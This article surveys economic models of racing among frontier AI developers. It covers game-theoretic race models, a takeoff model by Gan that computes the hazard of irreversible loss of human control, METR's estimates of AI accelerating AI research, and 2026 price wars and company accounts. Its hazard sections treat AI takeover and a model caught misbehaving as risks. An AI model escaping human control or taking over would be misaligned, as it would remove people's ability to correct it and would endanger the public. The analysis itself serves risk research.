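# Economic models of the transition to advanced AI and the incentives of its developers

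## The question and the economic tools it uses

Economic models of the transition to advanced AI describe, usually in equations, how the firms that build the most capable AI systems will behave as those systems approach and pass human ability. The models cover how fast the firms work, what they spend on safety, what they sell, when they release it and whether they can restrain one another. Most of the tools are ones that economists first developed to study patents, pollution and price wars.

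The central question is what an outsider should expect an AI developer to do, and what risks follow, if it responds to costs, prices and rivals much as an airline or a drug company does. A developer here means a firm that trains AI models at or near the frontier. The stakes come from several developers' goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Capability research makes models more powerful, and safety research makes them less likely to cause harm or escape human control. Both need the same chips and often the same people, so a firm in a hurry has a reason to skimp on safety.

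In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, reluctantly adopted the simplifying assumption that developers care only about profit. They did not find this plausible, but argued that other motives, such as a wish to avoid hurting people, rarely push against careful development, so the profit-only firm is a useful worst case. This argument seems too quick, because a founder who believes that a rival would build AGI badly has a non-financial reason to hurry. They also warned, more convincingly, that people who treat companies as indifferent to everything but profit may help to make them so.

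At the end of 2026, the main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) recounts that all five, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, signed a White House accord on AI safety controls in September. Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot compete with them, often with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers earn money mainly by selling subscriptions to chat assistants and by charging businesses for the text a model reads and writes for them. Google and Meta can also fund AI from advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to draw on, so they depend on sales and outside capital. In Gan's model, a developer divides its computing among serving customers, capability research and safety research, and only serving customers brings in revenue today.

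### Costs, harms and time

A fixed cost is one that a firm pays once, however many customers it has, and a marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. For a developer, training a model is a fixed cost, while inference, the computing that answers a user's request, is a marginal cost. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each subscriber uses $50 of computing a year. To break even in a year, the developer needs $1,050 from each subscriber if it has a million of them, but only $60 if it has a hundred million. If a price war lowers the price to $50, revenue covers the computing but none of the training cost.

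An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing letters to pensioners, the pensioners' losses do not appear in the developer's accounts. Firms tend to spend too little on preventing such harm because the savings go to others. Gan also applies the idea within the industry. Suppose a catastrophe would ruin three identical developers at once. A developer deciding whether to speed up counts only its own loss, which is a third of the industry's, and ignores the losses of the other two developers and the public.

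Discounting means valuing money less the later it arrives. It matters when a developer considers holding a model back for another year of testing. Gan assumes a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, at which $100 million due in a year is worth about $97 million now, so discounting gives the developer little reason to hurry. A young company whose investors want 20 percent a year has a stronger reason, since they would value the same sum at about $83 million.

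A hazard is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. In AI models it is usually the monthly chance of a catastrophe, for example that people lose control of a powerful system. To turn a hazard into a probability, add up the monthly values to get the cumulative hazard $H$, then apply

$$P = 1 - e^{-H}.$$

A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives $H = 0.12$ and $P = 1 - e^{-0.12} \approx 0.113$, or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if nothing went wrong in the earlier months. The difference grows over longer periods. At the same hazard, the probability is about 45 percent over five years and about 70 percent over ten. Adding up the monthly hazards would give 60 percent and 120 percent, and a probability can't exceed 100 percent.

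Hazard also affects a firm's plans as discounting does, because a firm values a profit less if it may not survive to collect it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, multiply each date's profit by both a discount factor and the probability of surviving to that date. At Gan's discount rate and a hazard of 1 percent a month, the $100 million due in a year is worth about $86 million instead of $97 million. The effect on speed is not obvious. A developer that can do nothing about the danger has more reason to take profits early, but one that can reduce the danger by slowing down improves its own chance of surviving.

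### Two games from the same two choices

The best choice for one developer depends on what its rivals do, so economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. If two developers each release a new model every month, and either would lose customers if it alone switched to twice a year, then monthly releases are an equilibrium, even if both firms would prefer that they both release twice a year.

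Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between racing (developing at full speed) and pacing (slowing capability research for safety). The numbers below are invented profits, with A's listed first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A earns 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A earns 2 by racing and nothing by pacing. So A races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and each earns 2, when both could have earned 3 by pacing. The game dates from around 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the story about prison sentences to Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the idea to psychologists.

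The game can also include a risk of disaster. If at least one developer races, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. This halves every expected profit except when both pace.

| Assurance game | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by pacing if B paces, but still does better by racing if B races. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. This game is also called the stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. With these profits, the switch happens once the chance of disaster passes 25 percent, because racing against a pacing rival is then worth less than 3.

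Askell and colleagues put the choice in a general form. Let $p$ be the probability that A gives to B's cooperating, which here means pacing. Let $a$ be A's payoff when both cooperate, $b$ when A cooperates alone, $c$ when A defects alone and $d$ when both defect. A should cooperate if

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b > p\,c + (1-p)\,d.$$

In the prisoner's dilemma above, no value of $p$ satisfies this, so trust is of no use by itself. In the assurance game, A should pace if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Askell and colleagues derive from the inequality five things that favour cooperation: more trust, a larger gain from mutual cooperation, less exposure for a firm that cooperates alone, a smaller advantage for a firm that defects alone and a worse outcome when everyone defects. If a fine, say, cut the lone racer's payoff in the assurance game from 2 to 1, A would need to see only a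 one-in-three chance that B will pace. If that payoff stayed at 2 but the developer left behind lost 1 instead of earning nothing, A would need to see a two-in-three chance.

Unlike a simple story about racing, this view explains why drug companies do not all abandon testing, even though they too gain by reaching the market first. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers have already made unsafe drugs expensive for the firms that sell them. Those pressures were weaker for AI in 2019, so the three recommended correcting false beliefs about rivals' interests, working jointly on safety problems, increasing outside oversight and rewarding firms for meeting higher standards. None of this requires firms to stop competing. Cooperation, as the three define it, means only that firms maintain an acceptable level of investment in responsible development.

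Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is simplified. It assumes that the firm that arrives first gains at least a moderate advantage, but in many industries latecomers do better by copying the pioneer. Real firms choose degrees of caution, may cut corners without noticing and often cannot tell whether a rival has kept its word. Most real rivals also meet repeatedly and can punish a defector, so a one-round table is too pessimistic in that respect. But a footnote adds that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a single round, leaving little time for punishment to work and so weakening the case for optimism.

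### From patent races to AI races

Formal models of firms racing for a discovery go back to the late 1970s. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical firms that each make one investment, which gives them a constant chance per unit of time of making the discovery. The first to succeed takes the whole reward. This chance is also a hazard, here of success, and the hazards of independent firms add together. One firm with a 2 percent monthly chance takes 50 months on average, while two such firms working separately produce a first discovery in an average of 25. In Loury's equilibrium, each firm invests less as more rivals join, but the discovery still comes sooner. Together the firms spend too much, because none accounts for how its own effort reduces the others' chances of winning, and too many firms enter.

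Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that competition in research can push innovation beyond the level that is best for society. The market may even produce research that is too fast and takes too little risk. Risk in their paper means uncertainty about the outcome of a research project, not the danger to the public that people now worry about with AI.

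In Loury's race, no firm can be ahead, because one that has been researching for five years is no closer to success than one that has just started. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) lets experience accumulate, which changes the results sharply. If two firms would both lose money by racing to the end, and one has a tiny head start, the leader will be the first to gain enough experience that staying in is profitable even against a rival. The follower foresees this and quits at the outset. Competition survives only if the follower has some way to jump ahead, either through a breakthrough at an intermediate stage or because the leader sees its rival's progress only after a delay.

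Followers that stay in the race try less hard than leaders. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, studied a two-stage race and found that the leader spends more than the follower, and that both increase their efforts if the follower catches up. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found a similar result in their main model, where efforts rise as the gap narrows. If this carries over to AI, developers should compete hardest when they are nearly level.

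Gilbert (2006) surveyed this literature in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* and concluded that economic theory offers many predictions about how competition affects innovation, but none that holds in all conditions. The effect depends largely on whether an inventor can keep imitators out and on how much existing profit a new product would replace. Gilbert took this to mean that somebody has to check which model fits the market at hand, not that the models are useless.

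In these patent races, a firm can lose no more than its money. The AI models added a disaster that hits every contestant, including the winner. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the first such model of an AI race, in which a disaster leaves every team with a payoff of zero. Askell and colleagues followed in 2019 with an analysis of cooperation between companies. Economists were slow to join in. In August 2023, Siegmann's *Economics and AI Risk* still noted that academic work on the governance and economics of AI development was often missing. A series of papers followed in 2025 and 2026, some by people who had worked on the patent races. Drew Fudenberg, who co-wrote the 1983 paper on head starts, also wrote one of the new papers with Koh, and they single out the shared risk of disaster as what separates their model from the older ones.

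The newer papers disagree about whether a shared disaster restrains anybody. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it does not, because the loss enters every player's payoff identically and so cancels when a firm compares waiting with deploying, however large it is. In the assurance game above, this is true when the rival is already racing. A then faces the same even chance of ruin whatever it does, so it races. Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. In their model, each developer can see what the other is doing and change speed at any moment. If one firm pauses, its rival may be left alone in the lead, where the rival's own speed determines the danger. If that danger is great enough, the rival has reason to slow down too.

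## How economists model the transition itself

The assurance game above assumed a 50 percent chance of disaster. A model of the transition itself is meant to derive the probability of disaster from how fast development goes and how much safety research is done along the way. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built one and used it in several papers in 2026. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) gives the clearest account of where the danger comes from.

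The model follows one developer through a takeoff period, which begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. In the model, catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

### Compute, capability and safety knowledge

Compute means chips, with the data centres and electricity that run them. It grows exponentially:

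$$K(t) = K_0 e^{Gt}.$$

Here $t$ is time in months, $K_0$ is compute at the start and $G$ is its monthly growth rate. Gan sets $G = \ln 2 / 6 \approx 0.116$, so compute doubles every six months. The developer puts a share $x$ of its compute into capability research, a share $s$ into safety research and the remaining share $i$ into serving customers. At full speed these shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. Compute grows at the same rate whatever the developer does with it, so a firm that pauses for six months has twice as much compute when it resumes.

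An index $F$ measures capability, from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. It rises at the rate

$$\dot{F} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}.$$

$\dot{F}$ is the capability gained per month, and $xK$ is the compute in capability research. The exponent $\varepsilon$ determines how strongly the pace responds to that compute. Gan uses $\varepsilon = 1/2$, so four times the compute doubles the pace. The function $\phi(F)$ is the research productivity of a model of capability $F$, and it represents how AI speeds up AI research. In Gan's scenario, $\phi(F) = \theta e^{\rho F}$ with $\rho = \ln 10$, so the same compute produces research ten times as fast at the end as at the start. Gan chooses the constant $\theta$ so that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months.

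Compute grows eightfold in that time, which multiplies the pace of research by $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$. Better models multiply it by another 10, so research ends up about 28 times as fast as it began. The developer takes about 15 months to get through the first half of the capability index and 3 months to get through the second.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge $S$, which starts at zero:

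$$\dot{S} = \sigma\,y(s), \qquad y(s) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{s/s_0}.$$

The safety yield $\sigma$ is the knowledge gained per month at the full-speed safety share $s_0$, which is 5 percent. The multiplier $y(s)$ adjusts this yield when the share changes. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, since a developer also learns from studying its deployed models. The other half has diminishing returns to dedicated compute, so doubling the safety share to 10 percent raises learning by about a fifth, and putting every chip into safety research raises it to 2.7 times the usual rate.

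Capability and knowledge together determine the monthly hazard $\lambda$:

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}.$$

The term $h(F)$ is state risk, the danger per month of having a model of capability $F$ in use. The term $k(F)$ is step risk, the danger per unit of capability gained, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Multiplying $k(F)$ by $\dot{F}$ gives the step risk per month. The factor $e^{-S}$ represents the protection from safety knowledge. At Gan's yield of 0.086 a month, a month of ordinary safety research reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent, and eight months reduce it by about half.

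In the baseline, safety knowledge never goes out of date, so a technique that works on an early AI model protects equally well against every later one. This assumption is optimistic about safety research, because a much stronger model might defeat methods designed for a weaker one.

The cumulative hazard $H$ over a full-speed takeoff in Gan's scenario is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-1.39} \approx 0.75$.

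Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. The hazard rises from about 0.005 a month to 1.2, a rate at which a single month would carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that the danger then stops, for example because a top-level AI still under control can help to align its successors.

### Why slowing down can reduce the risk

State and step risk respond differently to speed, a distinction that goes back to Nick Bostrom in 2014. Without any safety knowledge, cumulative hazard would be

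$$H = \int_0^1 \frac{h(F)}{\dot{F}}\,dF + \int_0^1 k(F)\,dF.$$

$1/\dot{F}$ is the number of months the developer spends per unit of capability. A slower developer spends longer at each level, which raises the first integral, state risk. The second integral stays the same because the developer passes through the same capability levels at any speed. On this accounting, slowing down can only increase total risk.

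Slowing down helps only if safety knowledge grows in the meantime. The developer then reaches each level better protected, which reduces both kinds of risk. In Gan's model, one extra month of delay at the full-speed research share cuts cumulative hazard by 0.108 through added knowledge and raises it by 0.026 through longer exposure, for a net reduction of about 0.08. If a full-speed takeoff lasted only 9 months and carried the same 75 percent risk, exposure would add 0.064 a month and the net reduction would fall to about 0.05.

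A cut in research also causes less delay than its size suggests. Suppose the developer halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, derives the new finishing date from the total research that the takeoff requires. With $\varepsilon = 1/2$, half the compute gives $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71 percent, of the pace at any given moment and capability. The research capacity $(xK)^{\varepsilon}$ of a fixed share doubles every 12 months, half as fast as compute itself. In suitable units, a full-speed developer has therefore accumulated $2^{t/12} - 1$ of research by month $t$, and it finishes at month 18 with $2^{1.5} - 1 \approx 1.83$. The slower developer needs the same 1.83 but accumulates it at 71 percent of the rate, so it finishes when

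$$2^{t/12} - 1 = 1.83 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.59, \qquad t \approx 22.1.$$

The delay is 4.1 months, rather than the 7.5 months it would be if compute did not grow, because the slowed developer does more of its work later, when chips are more plentiful. The function $\phi$ does not affect the result, since both developers need the same accumulated research to reach $F = 1$. The total of 22.1 months therefore depends on the 18-month starting point, the growth of compute and $\varepsilon$, but not on how strongly AI speeds up AI research. In Gan's calibration, the probability of catastrophe at a 25 percent research share is about 66 percent, down from 75 percent.

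The risk of a delay also depends on when it happens. In Gan's numbers, keeping the first model in use for a month adds about 0.002 of state risk. Just before the end of a full-speed takeoff, a month's delay adds about 0.6, which means a chance of catastrophe above 40 percent. This seems to favour slowing down early.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favors slowing down late, arguing that haste is most dangerous then and that smarter AI makes each month of safety work more valuable. Gan's baseline leaves out the second benefit because it holds the yield $\sigma$ constant. A developer could also withdraw a dangerous model during a pause, as the paper recommends for a model caught misbehaving, and this would remove much of the state risk that Gan counts. The early pause looks better in Gan's baseline partly because of these simplifications.

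The model's treatment of step risk also seems too simple. It assumes that step risk depends on how far capability advances, not how fast, but a developer in a hurry may skip tests or miss warning signs during training. If so, slowing down would lower step risk too, and its benefit would be larger than the model implies.

### Where the numbers come from

The central inputs are judgments from a worked example that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. In the example, hypothetical outside assessors conclude that a full-speed takeoff would last a year and a half and carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that enforced risk limits could cut that chance to around 40 percent. The group said it was highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment, and gave the figures only "for the sake of example".

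| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of full-speed takeoff | 18 months | Judgment in the AI Futures Project example |
| Catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Same example |
| Catastrophe with risk limits | 40% | Same example, which Gan reads as a 12-month pause |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Illustrative; Anthropic's compute spending grew about this fast from mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
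| Shares for capability, safety and customers | 50%, 5%, 45% | Assumed; Anthropic's accounts put paying customers at 38% of compute spending at most |
| Response of research to compute, $\varepsilon$ | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Research speed-up from better models | Tenfold | Assumed |
| State risk as a share of full-speed hazard | Half | Assumed |

Gan derives the safety yield from the 40 percent figure. The calculation treats the risk limits as a year's pause at the start, during which safety research continues but compute stops growing. A 40 percent probability requires a cumulative hazard of 0.511. The pause adds 0.018, so the knowledge gained that year has to reduce the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, which gives $\sigma \approx 0.086$. Gan built this benefit into the model, so the model is not evidence that a year's pause works.

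Other forecasters put the risk lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan therefore reruns the main results at 25 percent. The length of the takeoff is just as uncertain. The AI Futures Project's own published forecasts have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

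The yield of safety research is the least certain input, because nobody has measured how much hazard a month of it removes. Gan calculates how much depends on it. Suppose a regulator caps the hazard from all developers together at 4.9 percent a month and allows at most a year's delay, so that the takeoff must end by month 30. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state risk would be 57 times the cap. Even if the developer used every chip for safety research, it would need at least 17.2 months to reduce that risk to the cap. If safety research were little more than half as productive as Gan's fitted value, this would take more than 30 months, and no policy could meet both the cap and the deadline.

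Gan does find a policy that works when safety research is 69 percent as productive as the fitted value. The developer spends a year on safety alone, then follows the capability path it would have taken at full speed. Compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. But customers get no compute for 30 months, and a company that depends on sales probably couldn't survive that.

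### Does AI speed up AI research?

Some evidence supports the assumption that better models speed up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this was already happening at Anthropic. Over 11 weeks, METR, an outside evaluator, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. It relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8).

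Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the current acceleration, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of it. If the central estimates are right, AI alone has raised the pace by about 70 percent.

The estimate is less certain than the headline figure implies. It drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure.

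New training methods can also produce a burst of progress, even without AI systems helping with the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR likewise thought that other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

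So the evidence supports a $\phi$ that rises with capability, but it does not establish a tenfold rise. Gan's index and Anthropic's use different scales, so a doubling on Anthropic's index is not a doubling of $\phi$. In Gan's equation, compute growth alone would double the pace every year, whereas METR compared recent progress with a single earlier rate from a period when compute was also growing.

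*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a better idea of the size of the leap. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Overall progress comes from training compute and better methods, so to double the pace through methods alone, they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both experiments and researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra estimates about 10 times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

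By the same rule, finding better methods ten times as fast would require a hundredfold speed-up in labour, even if ideas did not get harder to find. Gan's assumption thus goes far beyond anything METR observed, though it may still prove right. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Gan's takeoff period also starts later than the period METR studied, at a milestone that the median forecasts of AI Futures Project members place between 2027 and 2030.

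### What society should choose

Growth economists have asked a different question, namely how much danger a society should accept in exchange for becoming richer. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considers a society that can use AI for $T$ years and then stop. AI raises consumption by $g = 10$ percent a year but carries a $\delta = 1$ percent yearly risk of extinction. Society chooses $T$ to maximise

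$$e^{-\delta T}\,u\!\left(c_0 e^{gT}\right),$$

where $c_0$ is consumption today and $u$ is the wellbeing people get from consumption. The best moment to stop comes when a year of life is worth $g/\delta = 10$ times a year's consumption. Jones puts this ratio at about 6 today, and it rises as people grow richer.

How long society should accept the risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a curvature parameter $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$, the ratio takes 40 years to reach 10, during which society becomes about 55 times richer and accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction. At $\gamma = 2$, society stops after four or five years, having run a risk of about 4 percent. Jones also finds that people should tolerate much more danger if AI cures diseases, because extra years of life do not lose their value as extra consumption does.

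In a 2025 paper, Jones asks how much society should spend to reduce the danger. American agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than the country's yearly output per head. In most of Jones's simulations, the best policy is to spend at least 1 percent of output a year on safety, even if nobody cares about future generations. The result depends on the size of the risk and on how much of it the spending removes, which is close to the quantity nobody could supply for Gan's model. As Gan notes, Jones asks on the paper's last page whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI, should fund safety research.

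Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) find that faster technological development can lower cumulative risk when staying at the current level of technology is itself risky. As in the first integral above, moving quickly through a dangerous stage means fewer months of exposure. Richer societies are also willing to give up more consumption for safety, so growth brings protection sooner. In Gan's model, protection takes months of research, and a fast developer advances before it is ready. When the yield is set to zero, Gan too finds that slowing down only adds danger. The disagreement about speed is therefore largely about whether safety comes from growing wealth or from time spent on research.

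These growth models have no rival firms because a single planner, or society acting as one, chooses the speed or the spending. This setup suits questions about what would be best, but it cannot show whether a developer would stop after five years if a competitor carried on. Gan's basic model also has only one developer, which faces a deadline instead of a rival. Only the paper on prizes has several developers competing.

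*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models output and wages and leaves out catastrophe. Korinek and Suh define AGI as AI that can perform every task humans can, and they assume that AI automates less complex tasks first. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If the complexity of human tasks has a limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse. Wages can fall before then if automation outpaces investment in the machines and buildings that make workers productive. The outcome therefore depends mainly on how many very complex tasks exist. Firms compete for workers and capital, but the model takes the pace of automation as given, so no firm decides how fast AI improves or profits from reaching AGI first.

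## Prices, margins and imitation

A developer that hurries usually expects to profit from it. How much it profits depends on what a model costs to build and run, and on what customers will pay once a rival offers one just as good.

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) distinguishes the fixed cost of training a general model, the smaller fixed cost of adapting it to each field, such as medicine, and the marginal cost of inference. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, gives an idea of the proportions. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and about four times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure for research and development.

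### What equally good models sell for

Developers sell text by the token, a fragment of a word. Suppose firms A and B have equally good models, and each spends $4 to process a million tokens. If A charges $10, B can charge $9 and take every customer. A then has a reason to charge $8, and the undercutting continues until the price reaches $4, because any lower price would lose money on each sale. Economists call this Bertrand competition. A price of $4 leaves nothing to cover training, so a firm that foresees this outcome will not spend billions on a model that only equals one already for sale.

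A developer can charge more if its model is better or if its customers would find it costly to leave. When the rival sells at its marginal cost $c$, the highest price the developer can charge is

$$p = c + v + s,$$

where $v$ is the extra value of the better model to the customer and $s$ is the cost of switching, all per million tokens. Suppose A's model saves the customer $6 more in labour than B's. Suppose also that moving to B would mean $2,000 of reprogramming for a customer that plans to buy a thousand million tokens, which makes $s$ equal to $2. A can then charge $12. On the day B catches up, $v$ falls to zero and the price falls to $6.

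A firm that undercuts its rival also needs enough chips to serve the customers it wins. In 2026 chips were often scarce. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had to buy some of its computing under short-term commitments, which cost far more than its multi-year contracts. A firm without spare chips cannot take a rival's whole market, so both firms can keep their prices above cost.

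A glut of computing capacity would have the opposite effect. Kahn counts at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases that Anthropic has committed to, much of which it must pay for however little its customers use. Once a developer has to pay for a chip anyway, using it costs almost nothing extra. If demand fell short of these commitments, marginal cost would collapse, and prices could fall well below today's average cost of computing.

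### What a month of delay costs

Suppose a developer has a finished model that would earn $1 billion a month above inference cost until a rival matches it, when competition would eliminate that profit. The rival will finish on 1 July whatever the developer does. If the developer releases on 1 January, it collects six months of profit, or $6 billion. If it first spends January and February on further safety tests, it collects $4 billion. Each month of delay costs $1 billion, or about $33 million a day, and the developer can't recover the money later because its lead ends on 1 July either way.

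This price incentive to move quickly exists even if the developer doesn't know when its rival will catch up. If the rival has a 10 percent chance of catching up each month, the lead lasts ten months on average and has an expected value of $10 billion. After a month's delay, there is a 90 percent chance that the developer still has a lead to sell, so the first month of delay again costs $1 billion, reducing the expected value to $9 billion.

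The cost of delay is very different if the rival learns from the product itself. Suppose the rival needs six months after release to copy the model. A month's delay then postpones the lead by a month without shortening it. This costs about $15 million at Gan's discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, and about $90 million for investors who want 20 percent a year. The pressure to release early therefore comes from rivals who would develop a comparable model on their own. Imitators shorten the lead and make it less attractive to invest in gaining one.

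A billion dollars a month is a plausible figure. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, and after paying the cost of serving customers, it had about $2.3 billion a month left. Not all of this depended on having a better model than its rivals, and nobody outside the company can say how much did.

### How fast prices have fallen

Epoch AI used leading models' results on six benchmarks over three years to measure how quickly the price of reaching a given score fell. The rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, or by about a quarter every month. The data run from April 2023 to March 2025. The steepest falls came in the last year of that period, and Epoch AI was unsure they would continue.

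Other measures show smaller declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.23-fold on a harder one. Part of the difference may come from what each study counts. A model that reasons at length uses many more tokens on a problem, so the price per token can fall much faster than the price of a solution.

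Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, instead tracks prices within market tiers, comparing today's cheap models with earlier cheap models. The price of economy models halves every 1.10 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years. A customer who always buys from the economy tier therefore pays about 47 percent less each year for a better model. Prices fall much faster for customers who are content with an old level of performance.

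AI developers entered an open price war in the summer of 2026. In July, *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive was considering a 75 percent price cut to counter Anthropic's Claude and cheap Chinese models. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its small model, by 80 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart that shows why: at the old price, DeepSeek V4 Pro offered better quality for the cost of a task. On 22 September OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other.

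| Model line | Price in June or July 2026 | Price on 22 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna (small) | $1 in, $6 out | $0.10 in, $0.50 out |
| OpenAI Sol (mid-range) | $5 in, $30 out | $2 in, $10 out |
| Anthropic Opus (mid-range) | $5 in, $25 out | $4 in, $20 out |

Prices are per million tokens the model reads ("in") or writes ("out"). The earlier prices come from Woolf, and the later ones from *OpenAI和Anthropic开打“价格战”，同日推出“廉价模型”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

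Prices fell most where imitation is easiest. Luna's price fell by at least 90 percent in three months. At the top of the range, OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 both cost $10 for input and $50 for output, a hundred times as much as Luna. The two models were close rivals, but neither firm had started to undercut the other. Pressure on their prices may come from each firm's own cheaper models. Anthropic described the new Opus as a match for Fable 5.1 on most tasks, at 40 percent of the price per token.

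### What the accounts show

Prices can fall without margins shrinking, because the cost of running a model of given ability has fallen too. In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra noted that, according to many observers, the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of inference. By the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, presents the figure as an answer to doubts about the business.

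The figure leaves out research, which a developer cannot stop paying for without losing its lead. The third-quarter results include it.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | About 47% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion, before stock pay | $567 million, after all costs |

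Anthropic's figures come from its amended prospectus, as reported by Nolan. OpenAI publishes no accounts, so its figures come from press reports of what it told investors, including *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, adds that OpenAI's stock pay came to another $2.6 billion, which would bring the loss to $13.5 billion. The companies' revenues are also not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, as a second report from 金融界 explains.

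OpenAI's loss could come from selling tokens for less than they cost to produce or just as easily from research spending, and the reported figures don't separate the two. Anthropic's loss doesn't show that it sells tokens below cost either, and it includes $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion comes mostly from an accounting entry for notes that rose in value.

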